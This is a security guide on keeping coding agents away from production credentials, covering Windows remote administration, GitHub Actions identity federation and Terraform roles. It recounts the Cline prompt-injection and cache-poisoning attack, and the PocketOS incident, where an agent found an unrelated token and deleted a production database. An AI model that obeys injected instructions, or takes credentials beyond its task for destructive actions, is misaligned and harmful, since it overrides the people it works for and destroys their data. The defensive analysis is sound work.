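With ordinary RDP, Windows sends the user's credentials to the remote machine and keeps them there, where an attacker can use them even after the user disconnects. Windows has two modes that prevent this. In Remote Credential Guard, the remote machine sends its Kerberos requests back to the user's computer, which answers them without sending the credentials. In Restricted Admin mode, the session doesn't carry the user's identity, so it connects to other systems as the remote machine. The comparison below follows Microsoft's *Remote Credential Guard*.

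| | Ordinary RDP | Remote Credential Guard | Restricted Admin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remote machine receives the user's credentials | Yes | No | No |
| Programs there can act as the user elsewhere during the session | Yes | Yes | No |
| They can use the credentials after the session | Yes | No | No |
| Who may connect | Members of Remote Desktop Users | Members of Remote Desktop Users | Administrators of the remote machine |

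Suppose Ann uses Remote Credential Guard to connect to a Windows development host and starts a coding agent there. While she stays connected, the agent can log in to any server that accepts her login. Microsoft says an attacker may also keep some access for a limited time after she disconnects. Restricted Admin avoids both problems, but it requires Ann to be an administrator of the host, and an agent in her session may get those rights too.

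Restricted Admin also lets an attacker log in with only a stolen password hash, the scrambled form of the password that Windows stores. SANS explains that this works because the user no longer sends the password itself. A company should turn the mode on only where it needs it.

Remote Credential Guard and Restricted Admin mode both depend on a policy on the remote machine, "Remote host allows delegation of nonexportable credentials". Tenable's *Ensure 'Remote host allows delegation of non-exportable credentials' is set to 'Enabled'* recommends enabling it. The user can then choose a mode for each connection with `mstsc /remoteGuard` or `mstsc /restrictedAdmin`, or an administrator can enforce one on every client. Remote Credential Guard requires Kerberos and a remote machine in a traditional Active Directory domain, so it wouldn't work for a home set-up like Lhotka's.

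These modes protect a user from the remote machine but don't protect a live server from an agent on the user's laptop. Remote Credential Guard rejects saved passwords, but it accepts the user's current Windows sign-in, which the agent shares. For the agent's login to fail, the account signed in on the laptop must have no rights on the server.

### WinRM and Just Enough Administration

WinRM is the easiest of the three for an agent to use by accident. If Ann's everyday account is an administrator on a live server, the agent can run any PowerShell code there with `Invoke-Command -ComputerName WEB1`. Windows logs in with her Kerberos ticket, without a password prompt, so a search of the laptop for saved secrets would find nothing to remove.

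The defaults are better at the remote end. The server verifies Ann's identity but doesn't receive credentials it could use to log in elsewhere as her. A command that tries to connect from there to another server fails, which administrators call the *second hop* problem. For the same reason, an agent on a development host that Ann manages through WinRM can't use her login to reach other servers.

People often get around the second-hop failure with CredSSP, an option that sends the user's password to the server in clear text inside the encrypted connection, as PowerShell Magazine's *Accidental Sabotage* (2014) explains. The server then keeps the password in memory. Microsoft's guidance is confusing because it puts CredSSP at the top of a list of solutions "in order of preference" but also says to enable it only in the most trusted environments. A machine where a coding agent runs is not such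 an environment. Microsoft's *Credential Guard overview* says that programs that need CredSSP put credentials at risk even when the user has turned on Credential Guard, a feature that isolates secrets in memory. An agent trying to fix a second-hop error may well suggest CredSSP, and the user should refuse.

If a server must pass on a user's identity, *resource-based constrained delegation* is safer. The administrator lists on the final server which machines may connect to it on a user's behalf, and no password is sent. However, Microsoft says this method doesn't support a second hop that uses WinRM.

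A user who connects over WinRM may not need full administrator rights. **Just Enough Administration** (JEA) lets a company set up a WinRM *endpoint*, a named entry point that accepts only listed commands. The user connects with an ordinary account, and the server runs the commands under a temporary administrator account that it destroys when the session ends. The server can also keep a transcript. In Microsoft's example, staff who manage DNS, the service that translates names into network addresses, can restart the DNS server without getting control of the whole domain.

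If the list of commands allowed in a Just Enough Administration (JEA) session includes one that can start any program or write any file, the user can probably turn the session into full administrator access. VerSprite's *Swimming in the Deep End* calls JEA highly under-utilised and names its learning curve as a concern.

### Administration from a machine without an agent

Some tasks need a full administrator, who should work from a computer that runs no agents. Microsoft's *Implementing Secure Administrative Hosts* describes three kinds of administrative host: a workstation used only for administration, a server that administrators connect through (a **bastion host** or jump host), and a server that gives each administrator their own virtual machine. With a bastion host, the live servers' firewalls accept administrative connections only from that host.

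A bastion offers less protection if developers connect to it from the laptop where the agent runs. An agent that can log in to the bastion as the developer can also reach the hosts behind it, and malware on the laptop can record what the developer types. VPNCentral recommends jump hosts but lists them among the exposed systems when developers connect to them directly from their laptops. A hardware key that requires a touch for every login makes this setup considerably safer. A separate workstation is safer still, because the connection doesn't involve the laptop.

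Remote Credential Guard works only for direct connections, not through Microsoft's Remote Desktop Gateway, so a company that uses the gateway as its RDP bastion has to choose between them.

### How a Windows team could make the move

Suppose four developers maintain a book wholesaler's ordering site. It runs on two Windows servers, `WEB1` and `DB1`, in a domain called `BOOKS`. Each developer's everyday account is an administrator on both servers, and most of their PCs hold saved RDP passwords. One of them, Ben, has just installed a coding agent.

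The team first lists what people do on the servers. They mostly log in to restart the site when it hangs. Less often, they install updates or change database settings.

They then buy a small PC, `ADMIN1`, which has no coding agent, editor or e-mail. Each developer gets a second account, such as `ben-adm`, with administrator rights on the servers. A domain policy stops these accounts from logging on to development PCs, so Ben can't use his for convenience one evening and leave its credentials there. The team removes the everyday accounts from the administrator and Remote Desktop groups on both servers. Next, it limits RDP on each server to connections from `ADMIN1`:

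```powershell
Set-NetFirewallRule -DisplayGroup 'Remote Desktop' -RemoteAddress 10.20.0.5
```

On `DB1` it restricts WinRM in the same way. On `WEB1` it leaves WinRM open to the development PCs and creates a JEA endpoint, so that nobody has to walk over to `ADMIN1` for a restart:

```powershell
# On WEB1, inside the folder of an installed PowerShell module
New-PSRoleCapabilityFile -Path .\RoleCapabilities\SiteRestart.psrc `
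  -VisibleCmdlets 'Get-Service',
    @{ Name = 'Restart-Service'
       Parameters = @{ Name = 'Name'; ValidateSet = 'OrderSite' } }

New-PSSessionConfigurationFile -Path .\SiteRestart.pssc `
  -SessionType RestrictedRemoteServer -RunAsVirtualAccount `
  -TranscriptDirectory 'C:\Transcripts' `
  -RoleDefinitions @{
    'BOOKS\Developers' = @{ RoleCapabilities = 'SiteRestart' } }

Register-PSSessionConfiguration -Name SiteRestart -Path .\SiteRestart.pssc
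```

The first command lets members list services and restart only the one called `OrderSite`. The second sets who may connect and where the transcripts go, and the third activates the endpoint. Ben now connects with `Enter-PSSession -ComputerName WEB1 -ConfigurationName SiteRestart`.

Finally, the team deletes the old `.rdp` files and saved logins from the development PCs, and changes any password that somebody had saved there. It also turns on Windows LAPS, which gives every machine its own local administrator password and changes it automatically. Microsoft recommends this because a shared password taken from one PC would open all the others. For Ben's agent, the result is as follows:

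| Action by the agent on Ben's PC | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Open a desktop on `DB1` | Works with the saved password | The firewall blocks the connection |
| Delete the site's files on `WEB1` through WinRM | Works with Ben's Kerberos ticket | The default endpoint rejects Ben's account, and the JEA endpoint has no such command |
| Restart the ordering site | Works | Works, and the transcript records it |

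The agent could still annoy customers by restarting the site repeatedly. If the team thinks that risk is too high, it can also close WinRM on `WEB1` to the development PCs and do every restart from `ADMIN1`. The team should also test from a development PC that the blocked ports are closed.

When Ben has to change a database setting, he signs in to `ADMIN1` as `ben-adm` and runs `mstsc /v:DB1 /remoteGuard`. Neither machine runs an agent, so it does little harm that programs on `DB1` could act as `ben-adm` while he is connected. If the team suspects that someone has broken into a server, it should use Restricted Admin to connect to it instead.

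Walking to `ADMIN1` is a minor inconvenience for a job that comes up twice a month. It becomes a nuisance if the developers also have to go there to copy each new version of the site to `WEB1` by hand, perhaps several times a day. They would soon be tempted to give an everyday account its old rights back, unless an automated system with its own login installs the releases for them.

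## Cline's release pipeline in February 2026: separating deployment from the agent

A deploy pipeline can install releases with its own login, so developers and their agents don't need one. But the pipeline then holds some of the company's most powerful credentials, and agents now run inside pipelines too. In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of the open-source coding agent Cline with a token that the project's release jobs had used.

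### How a change reaches production

Suppose the bookshop keeps its code on GitHub and uses GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. A *workflow* is a file in the folder `.github/workflows` that lists jobs and the events that start them. Each job runs on a *runner*, a machine that GitHub or the company provides. Ann asks her agent to correct the delivery charges, and the change goes through these steps:

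1. The agent edits the code on its own branch, a parallel version of the project. It then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge that branch into the main one.
2. Automatic tests run against a test database, without any production credential.
3. A colleague reads the change and approves it.
4. Someone merges the change into `main`. This branch is *protected*, so GitHub rejects changes that haven't come through an approved pull request.
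5. The merge starts the deploy job, which asks GitHub for an identity token, a signed statement of which job is running.
6. The job sends this token to AWS. AWS checks it and replies with temporary keys for a role called `shop-deploy`.
7. The job installs the new version, and the keys later expire by themselves.

Steps 5 and 6 use **identity federation**, the exchange of a signed statement for a short-lived credential. Nobody has to store an AWS key on GitHub or on a laptop, so an agent that searches either place won't find one.

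The agent should have its own GitHub account, without administrator rights. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, but an agent using a developer's login could approve a colleague's pull request. With an administrator's login, it could also turn off branch protection.

The workflow file for the deploy job could look like this:

```yaml
name: deploy
on:
  push:
    branches: [main]
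permissions:
  contents: read
  id-token: write          # the job may request an identity token
jobs:
  deploy:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    environment: production
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v5
      - uses: aws-actions/configure-aws-credentials@v5
        with:
          role-to-assume: arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/shop-deploy
          aws-region: eu-west-1
      - run: ./deploy.sh
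```

A GitHub *environment* is a named set of rules and secrets for certain jobs. The bookshop's administrator lets only jobs on `main` use the `production` environment, and can also require a named person to approve each one before it starts.

### What AWS has to check

Anyone with a GitHub account can get a correctly signed identity token for a job in their own repository. AWS therefore has to check what is in the token as well as the signature. The most important field is the *subject*, which for the bookshop's deploy job would be:

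```text
repo:bookshop@4182/shop@7730:environment:production
```

The first part identifies the repository. The last part normally contains the branch, but for a job that uses an environment it contains the environment's name instead. GitHub then checks the branch by allowing only `main` to use `production`. If the bookshop wants AWS to check the branch too, an administrator can have GitHub add the branch to the subject.

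The role `shop-deploy` has a trust policy that sets who may use it. This one is correct:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Principal": {
      "Federated": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:oidc-provider/token.actions.githubusercontent.com"
    },
    "Action": "sts:AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity",
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": {
        "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
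        "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub":
          "repo:bookshop@4182/shop@7730:environment:production"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The `aud` field shows which service the token is for. A hurried administrator might replace the `sub` line with a looser condition:

```json
"StringLike": {
  "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub": "repo:bookshop@4182/shop@7730:*"
}
```

The deployment would work just as well with this rule, so nobody would notice the mistake. But the asterisk accepts every job in the repository:

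| Job | End of the subject | Correct rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment after a merge | `environment:production` | Accepts | Accepts |
| Tests on a pull request | `pull_request` | Refuses | Accepts |
| A workflow on a branch that the agent has just pushed | `ref:refs/heads/agent-fix` | Refuses | Accepts |
| An agent that answers new bug reports | `ref:refs/heads/main` | Refuses | Accepts |

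A job can request a token only if its workflow includes the `id-token: write` line, but an agent that can edit workflows can add that line. The last row is easy to overlook. Jobs triggered by bug reports run on the default branch, so even a rule that accepts only `main` would let this agent in.

The numbers after the `@` signs are permanent IDs. Subjects used to contain only names, so if an organisation gave up its name, whoever registered it next could get tokens with the old subject. GitHub (2026) therefore adds the IDs for all repositories created after July 15, 2026, while most older ones keep the old format until their owners opt in. GitHub at first joined the name and number with a hyphen, but names can also contain hyphens, so a new organisation could have picked a name that looked like someone else's name and number. According to Boost Security's *Sleeper Squats*, this almost defeated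 the protection the IDs were meant to add. GitHub has since replaced the hyphen with `@`.

### Terraform: who may plan and who may apply

At DataTalks.Club, the agent ran both `terraform plan` and `terraform apply` with one engineer's AWS keys. In a pipeline, each command can have its own role:

| Who | AWS role | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | None | Edit the Terraform files and read the text of a plan |
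| The plan job | `shop-plan`, for subjects ending in `environment:plan` | Read live resources and the state file; save the finished plan |
| The apply job | `shop-apply`, for subjects ending in `environment:production` | Change live resources and the state file |

The plan job runs on each pull request, so that reviewers can see what the change would do. It runs again after the merge, because the live system may have changed in the meantime:

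```sh
# Plan job, with shop-plan
terraform plan -lock=false -out=tfplan
terraform show tfplan      # the text that the reviewer reads

# Apply job, with shop-apply, after a person has approved it
terraform apply tfplan
```

When given a saved plan, Terraform makes only the changes in it, and it fails if the state has changed since the plan was saved. The reviewer can therefore be sure that Terraform won't make any other changes.

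Reading the plan matters because a destructive change can look harmless in the code. The agent might add `storage_encrypted = true` to the bookshop's database settings, which sounds like a security improvement. But AWS can't encrypt an existing database in place, so Terraform would plan to delete the database and create an empty one. The plan shows this as "1 to destroy".

A read-only plan job still carries some risk. Terraform files can start other programs during a plan, so unreviewed code runs with the rights of `shop-plan`, which can read the passwords in the state file. The administrator can reduce the risk by requiring a person's approval for the `plan` environment too. The saved plan may also contain passwords, even when Terraform hides them in its text output. The pipeline should pass that plan file to the apply job through storage that the agent can't read, which rules out GitHub's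 ordinary build artifacts if the agent has access to the repository.

### The agent that sorted Cline's bug reports

Cline's maintainers added an agent to their GitHub Actions on December 21, 2025. Whenever someone opened an issue (a public bug report or request), a workflow started Claude Code to read it and respond. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run shell commands on the runner.

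In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan, showed that instructions in an issue's title could make the agent run a stranger's code. The agent did so in all of his tests, which he ran in a copy of the repository.

The job had little worth stealing. Its only secrets were a GitHub token that could read the code and write to issues, and the key for the language model. However, it shared a cache with the other workflows on the default branch, including the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. The cache stored downloaded packages so that later jobs didn't have to fetch them again. Someone who controlled the issue agent could replace these packages with altered ones and wait for the nightly job to load them. The altered code would then run in the job that held the publishing tokens.

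The pipeline therefore lacked a boundary between a job that read text from strangers and a job that held release credentials. The maintainers had restricted what the agent's token could do to the repository, but the agent could still use the cache to run code in a job with more privileges.

The tokens for nightly test versions could also publish regular releases. Khan found that the two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, issue tokens per publisher, not per extension. On npm, the nightly and regular versions of the command-line program belonged to the same package. Cline told Khan that regular releases needed a maintainer's approval, but this applied to the release job, and someone with the nightly token could publish without running that job.

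### Forty-seven days from report to release

Khan reported the problem on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting form and by e-mail. He tried three more times over the next five weeks but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on February 9. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the team removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began to replace its tokens.

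The next day an anonymous person e-mailed Khan saying they had working Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX. Khan passed this on, and Cline told him on February 11 that it had revoked all the old tokens. But somebody had deleted the wrong npm token. The team had checked npm's token page for the organisation and seen no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used this token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only changes to the package were a new version number and a script that installed OpenClaw, the round-the-clock agent that Huang ran on his Raspberry Pi. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and then revoked the right token.

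*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. This is consistent with *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026), which gives 418,545 downloads in 30 days for the package as a whole, or about 4,650 per eight hours on average.

Likhith calls OpenClaw a particularly dangerous payload because it can run commands, read secrets and keep running after a restart, but Plate compares the attack to a prank because the script installed OpenClaw without starting its background service. Plate's reading fits the evidence better, since the script contained only an install command. But the attacker could have added the code from the Nx attack just as easily, and might then have stolen secrets from thousands of machines.

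The token probably leaked through the issue agent, though this hasn't been publicly proven. Khan saw signs of cache tampering in failed nightly jobs between January 31 and February 3. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a separate investigation, concludes that the attacker found Khan's public test material and used it before he published. Rizwan confirms that the route existed and that someone used the exposed token, but doesn't describe the theft.

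Neither the issue agent nor the shared cache could affect Cline's plugin for JetBrains editors, because the plugin had its own repository and publishing credentials.

### Publishing without a stored token

Cline now publishes to npm only through **trusted publishing**, which applies identity federation to software packages. The maintainers tell npm which repository and workflow may publish a package. The release job presents its identity token, and npm lets it publish for a short time. npm also attaches a provenance record, the kind of signature that the fake Nx packages lacked.

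Cline had set up trusted publishing before the attack but had not turned off token publishing, so npm still accepted the token. Plate found that npm's records for a nightly version listed GitHub Actions as the trusted publisher, while version 2.3.0 came from an ordinary account. npm's documentation strongly recommends restricting token publishing once trusted publishing works.

StepSecurity, the company Likhith writes for, flagged the release after 14 minutes, partly because it lacked a provenance record. However, the release remained available on npm for hours.

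Trusted publishing makes a stolen token useless, but it doesn't protect against someone who can run code inside the release job. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* describes such an attack, apparently the one on TanStack in May 2026. The attackers altered a cache that the release workflow used, so the project's real pipeline published the malicious versions with valid provenance.

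npm's own check also had a weakness. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports that npm recognised a trusted repository by its name and not by its permanent ID. The security company Bloom found more than 1,500 packages that someone could have attacked this way. GitHub, which owns npm, fixed the flaw on October 2, almost four months after Bloom's report.

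*Staged publishing*, which npm introduced in May 2026, covers more of these cases. The pipeline uploads a new version, but npm holds it until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. According to GitHub, this separates the credentials in a pipeline from the power to release. The maintainer still has to notice that something is wrong, which is hard if the pipeline has built a poisoned package from clean source code. A release that nobody planned, like Cline's version 2.3.0, would be much easier to catch. InfoQ (2026) notes that staged and trusted publishing are both still optional and that projects have adopted them unevenly.

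### Separate caches, runners and tokens

Cline removed caching from every workflow that handles publishing credentials. Khan had recommended this, arguing that the integrity of a release matters more than saving a few minutes of build time.

GitHub then closed the most direct route. According to its *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), since June 26, 2026, jobs that outsiders can trigger on the default branch can read the shared cache but not write to it. This would have stopped the issue agent from altering the nightly job's packages. Scheduled jobs and jobs that run after a merge can still write to the cache, so an attacker may be able to use one that handles text from strangers, such as an agent that summarises the day's issues every evening. GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run on their own machines, may not have the restriction.

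Runners can also carry files from one job to another. GitHub's own runners start fresh for each job, but a company that uses its own machines often keeps them running between jobs, so an agent could leave a changed program behind for the next release. Release jobs need a separate machine or one that is wiped after every job.

The agent job should get as few rights as possible, including on the runner. Cline's case shows that a nearly read-only GitHub token isn't enough when the agent also has a shell. Khan advised limiting the agent to reading files and running the few GitHub commands it needed. Cline removed the agent and said that any future automation would be read-only, without shell access.

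An agent can still sort issues under these limits if a second job applies the labels. At the bookshop, the agent's job could read a new issue and output one word, such as `delivery`. A short script in the second job would check that the word is one of five permitted labels and then apply it. A hidden instruction in the issue could then cause nothing worse than a wrong label. GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which became generally available in October 2026, separate the jobs in a similar way. However, InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protection doesn't cover custom jobs or workflows that give the agent direct write permission.

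Other projects have made similar mistakes. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee Security found comparable set-ups in over 100 public repositories. Worty and Madder's *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (November 2026) describes an attack path from an agent that labelled OpenAI's GitHub issues towards Codex's npm package.

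A newer default setting wouldn't have helped Cline, whose agent responded to new issues. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announces a block on a different event, which lets outsiders' pull requests start jobs with access to a public repository's secrets.

### Workflow files and required reviewers

An agent that can change workflow files may be able to run them without a review. If it pushes a branch with a new workflow that runs on every push, GitHub runs that workflow immediately, and the job can read any repository-level secret. Branch protection on `main` does not prevent this, because nothing has reached `main`.

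Attackers also look for pipeline secrets when they steal a developer's login. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) describes a campaign that began on November 10, in which an attacker used stolen GitHub credentials to push malware into tens of thousands of repositories. The malware ran in more than 1,800 of them and sent the attacker pipeline secrets and cloud credentials.

The agent's GitHub token should therefore lack the separate permission to change workflows. SSH keys have no such separate permission, so an agent that pushes code with Ann's SSH key can also change workflow files. The bookshop can also make Ann a *code owner* of `.github/workflows`, so nobody can merge a change to that folder without her approval. This protects `main`, but it doesn't stop a workflow on another branch from running.

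By default, everyone who can write to a GitHub repository can trigger its workflows, but since June 2026 an administrator can also limit this to certain people, roles or apps (GitHub, 2026). If the agent's account isn't among them, it can push code without starting any jobs. A person then has to start the tests for each of its changes, which is a nuisance if the agent normally corrects its own work until the tests pass.

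The environment protects production credentials more firmly. If the bookshop needs a stored secret for a service that doesn't support federation, it can attach the secret to `production`. GitHub releases it only to jobs that meet the environment's rules, so a workflow on the agent's branch can't get it. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) describes a change for pull requests, where these rules now depend on the reference the job runs on, not on the branch the contributor proposes.

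*Required reviewers* add a person to this check. The deploy job waits until one of them approves it, and an administrator can stop people from approving jobs they started themselves. This approval comes after code review, when the reviewer can see the final Terraform plan, and it lets a team hold a late Friday merge until Monday.

### The cost for a small team

Identity federation takes little work once it is running, and the team no longer has to replace keys. Approvals take time with every change, and on a two-person team, one illness or holiday can delay a release.

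A developer who works alone can still review the agent's work. If the agent opens pull requests from its own account, the developer can approve and merge them, which is one more reason not to share a login with the agent. The developer's own changes get no independent review, but the agent still can't deploy by itself.

A small team should also check what its GitHub plan includes before it sets its rules. GitHub has limited required reviewers in private repositories to its most expensive plan, and free accounts can't protect branches in private repositories. A team without these features can keep the deployment workflow in a second repository that the agent can't open, and start it by hand after a review. Cline's JetBrains plugin had much the same protection because it was in a separate repository.

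Nightly releases are a harder case, because few maintainers want to approve one every night. Khan suggests publishing them as a separate package, with credentials that work only for that package. The nightly job can then run unattended, and an attacker who takes it over can reach only people who chose to install test versions.

For a hobby site with good backups, a protected branch and a federated role are probably enough.

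### Harmful changes that reviewers approve

As with database migrations on Replit, the pipeline will deploy a harmful change if reviewers approve it. For example, a hidden instruction might lead an agent to add code that sends customer data elsewhere, and once reviewers approve that code, the job runs it with valid production credentials.

Agents also produce a lot of code to review. Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026) cites an ArmorCode survey of 200 senior security and technology leaders, 40% of whom named the volume of AI-generated code awaiting human review as their top software security challenge. It also cites a New Relic study in which AI-generated code introduced nearly twice as many critical faults in operation as peer-reviewed code written by engineers. Both companies sell products for these problems. New Relic's comparison may also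 partly measure the effect of peer review, which would still be a reason to review an agent's code at least as carefully as a colleague's.

Large pull requests are harder to review. A reviewer will probably notice a deleted table in a 20-line change but could miss it in 2,000 lines. The team can ask the agent for small changes and require separate pull requests for database migrations.

Some checks don't depend on the reviewer's attention. The bookshop's pipeline could stop whenever a Terraform plan would delete something:

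```sh
terraform show -json tfplan |
  jq -e 'all(.resource_changes[]?; .change.actions | index("delete") | not)'
```

The command returns an error if Terraform's plan would delete any resource, even to replace it. The change to the database's encryption would therefore fail even after two people had approved it. Ann would have to handle a genuine deletion separately, with the temporary elevation described earlier. The check belongs in a workflow file, where the agent can't remove it.

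The team should also limit the pipeline's own role. If `shop-apply` has no permission to delete databases or turn off their deletion protection, AWS will refuse these actions even if reviewers miss them in a change. This can't protect customer data from faulty code in the website itself, because the website has to read and change that data. The bookshop can release changes to the website to a small share of visitors first and watch for errors, but code that copies customers' addresses may not cause errors.

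## PocketOS in April 2026: an infrastructure token left in a file

Reviews and narrow pipeline roles do little to protect a live system if a developer's machine still holds another credential for it. PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. It had a token for its hosting provider in a file on a developer's machine. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent found the token and used it to delete the company's production database.

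### Nine seconds

About 30 hours later, PocketOS founder Jer Crane published the fullest account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He writes that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in *staging*, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a *volume*, the virtual disk where a database keeps its files.

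The volume was at Railway, the hosting company whose customers had earlier lost data through Prisma's shadow database. To delete it, the agent needed a Railway token, so it went looking and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses that lead to its services. The agent then sent Railway a request of this form:

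```sh
curl https://backboard.railway.com/graphql/v2 \
  --header "Authorization: Bearer $TOKEN" \
  --data '{"query": "mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: \"VOLUME-ID\") }"}'
```

A *mutation* is a request that changes something. This one contains only a token and the volume's ID, with no environment name or confirmation. Railway's API accepts requests from anywhere on the internet, and the token allowed deletion, so all three conditions for harm held. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

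The volume's backups disappeared with it, and the newest copy Crane could still restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from card payments, calendars and confirmation e-mails.

### How the data came back

Railway recovered the data, as Crane announced in a post on April 27. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes the post and describes the recovery as apparently complete. The site's earlier article, *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, had reported that months of essential data were gone because early coverage repeated what Crane knew at the time.

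In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, its employee Abdelwahab writes that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The recovered data probably came from these, though he doesn't quite say so. He adds that the deletion made the customer's own backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, so some of those may have survived too. Crane could not reach either kind himself and had to wait for Railway.

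Other customers may not get the same help. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) described in *Postgress volume lost* deleting the wrong volume with the same mutation while trying to repair a database. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. In September, a customer whose live tables had turned up empty posted *Volume data loss*, asking about hidden snapshots. Railway's support bot answered that automatic snapshots were not available to restore the data.

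### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain its action. The agent answered that it had guessed instead of checking, run a destructive action nobody requested, and violated every principle it was given. Crane presented this as a written confession, as did many headlines.

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. Like the Replit agent that claimed to have panicked, the model composed its answer afterwards from the text of the session and Crane's question, with no record of the actual cause. Because the question presumed a fault, the model would probably have apologized whatever the cause. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* also advises caution because some of the details come from the chatbot.

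In its answer, the agent quoted an instruction never to guess and a system rule against destructive git commands, such as overwriting a project's history. Deleting a volume through Railway's API is not a git command, so the agent had stretched the second rule to cover what it did. It also wrote that it had expected the deletion to affect only staging. This fits the task, but a model could just as easily infer it from the transcript afterwards.

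The session log would be better evidence, particularly anything the model wrote before it sent the request. An investigator could also repeat the task many times in a copy of the system, changing one detail at a time, such as the volume's label. If a clear "production" label stopped the deletions, the agent had probably confused the two environments. If the deletions continued, better labels would not have protected PocketOS's data. A token without permission to delete volumes would have prevented the deletion in either case.

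### What the token could do

Crane wrote that Railway's form contained no warning about the token's power. He also claimed that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token is "effectively root". Abdelwahab replied that PocketOS had used an *account token*, the broadest kind, and that "the right scope existed". But he conceded that the form didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access.

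Crane was wrong about environments. A Railway *project* contains environments such as staging and production, and a *workspace* contains a team's projects. According to Railway's *Public API*, a project token works only for one environment in one project. A version of Railway's *Public API Reference* from August 2025, eight months before the deletion, already listed project tokens alongside the broader ones.

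He was right that tokens can't be restricted by operation. None of the three kinds of API token can be limited to, say, managing domains. In *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, brezzy1337 asked Railway for read-only tokens and lists of permitted mutations. The complaint about the form also has support. In early 2026, jjao pointed out in *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working* that users got an account token, the most powerful kind, by leaving the workspace field blank, and that the documentation didn't explain this.

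Railway also supports OAuth, a standard that lets a user approve a program's access in the browser. The user chooses which workspaces or projects the program can access, and the program gets viewer, member or admin rights there. The table shows how Railway's rules would apply to the agent's request with each credential.

| Credential | Where it works | Deleting the production volume |
|---|---|---|
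| Account token | Everything the user can access | Permitted |
| Workspace token | Every project in one workspace | Permitted in that workspace |
| Project token for staging | Staging in one project | Should be refused |
| Project token for production | Production in one project | Refused as written; probably permitted with a different header |
| OAuth, viewer or member | Workspaces or projects the user selected | Probably refused |
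| OAuth, admin | Workspaces or projects the user selected | Permitted until the token expires |

The refusal in the fourth row is due only to the request's header. Project tokens go in `Project-Access-Token`, and the agent's request used `Authorization`. An agent that looked up the error could fix this by changing one line.

The staging row is less certain than it looks. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a *volume instance*, which is the volume in one environment. `volumeDelete` takes the volume's ID, and the user report *Detached volumes can't be deleted* found no mutation in the API's schema for deleting a single instance. If staging and production are two instances of one volume, the documentation doesn't settle whether a staging token could delete both. A team can avoid this uncertainty by keeping staging and production in separate projects.

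A Railway employee told brezzy1337 that an OAuth token needs an admin scope to delete a service, but that personal API tokens are exempt from this check. The same rule probably applies to deleting volumes.

The production row weakens Railway's defence. PocketOS wanted to manage domains, presumably those of its live services. The narrowest API token for that job would have been a project token for production. That token would have protected the company's other projects but left this database exposed, because Railway limits where a token works but not what it can do there.

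Some other hosts require specific permissions to delete volumes or backups. Akamai's *Delete a volume* lists `volumes:read_write` as the required scope at Linode, so a token without it can't delete a volume even if it can manage servers. Northflank's *Delete volume backup* lists a separate permission for that action. With permissions like these, a token for managing domains could have leaked without endangering the data.

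Railway's customers can still keep the token off developers' laptops. Someone who changes domains once a month can use the dashboard. If a script has to change them every day, the deploy pipeline can hold the token. The worst choice is an account token on a developer's machine, since it works for everything the user can access. A workspace token is only somewhat better, and Railway tells customers in *Access groups* to treat one as equivalent to a workspace admin's access.

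### Reversing a deletion and preventing one

Within days, Railway changed `volumeDelete` to schedule deletion for 48 hours later. The dashboard had already worked this way for some time, according to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026). Railway also delayed the deletion of backups, so the volume and its backups should now both be available during those 48 hours.

With **delayed deletion**, Railway still accepts the request from the same token, and the live service may fail until somebody restores the volume. But it would have spared Crane the wait for Railway's engineers if he had noticed in time. If an agent at the bookshop deletes the live volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the 48 hours end at 6 p.m. on Sunday, and an administrator who first looks at 9 a.m. on Monday is 15 hours too late. Railway e-mails a restoration link when someone deletes a volume in the dashboard, and after the change its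 staff described the same link to muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*. The e-mail should go to an address that somebody reads at the weekend.

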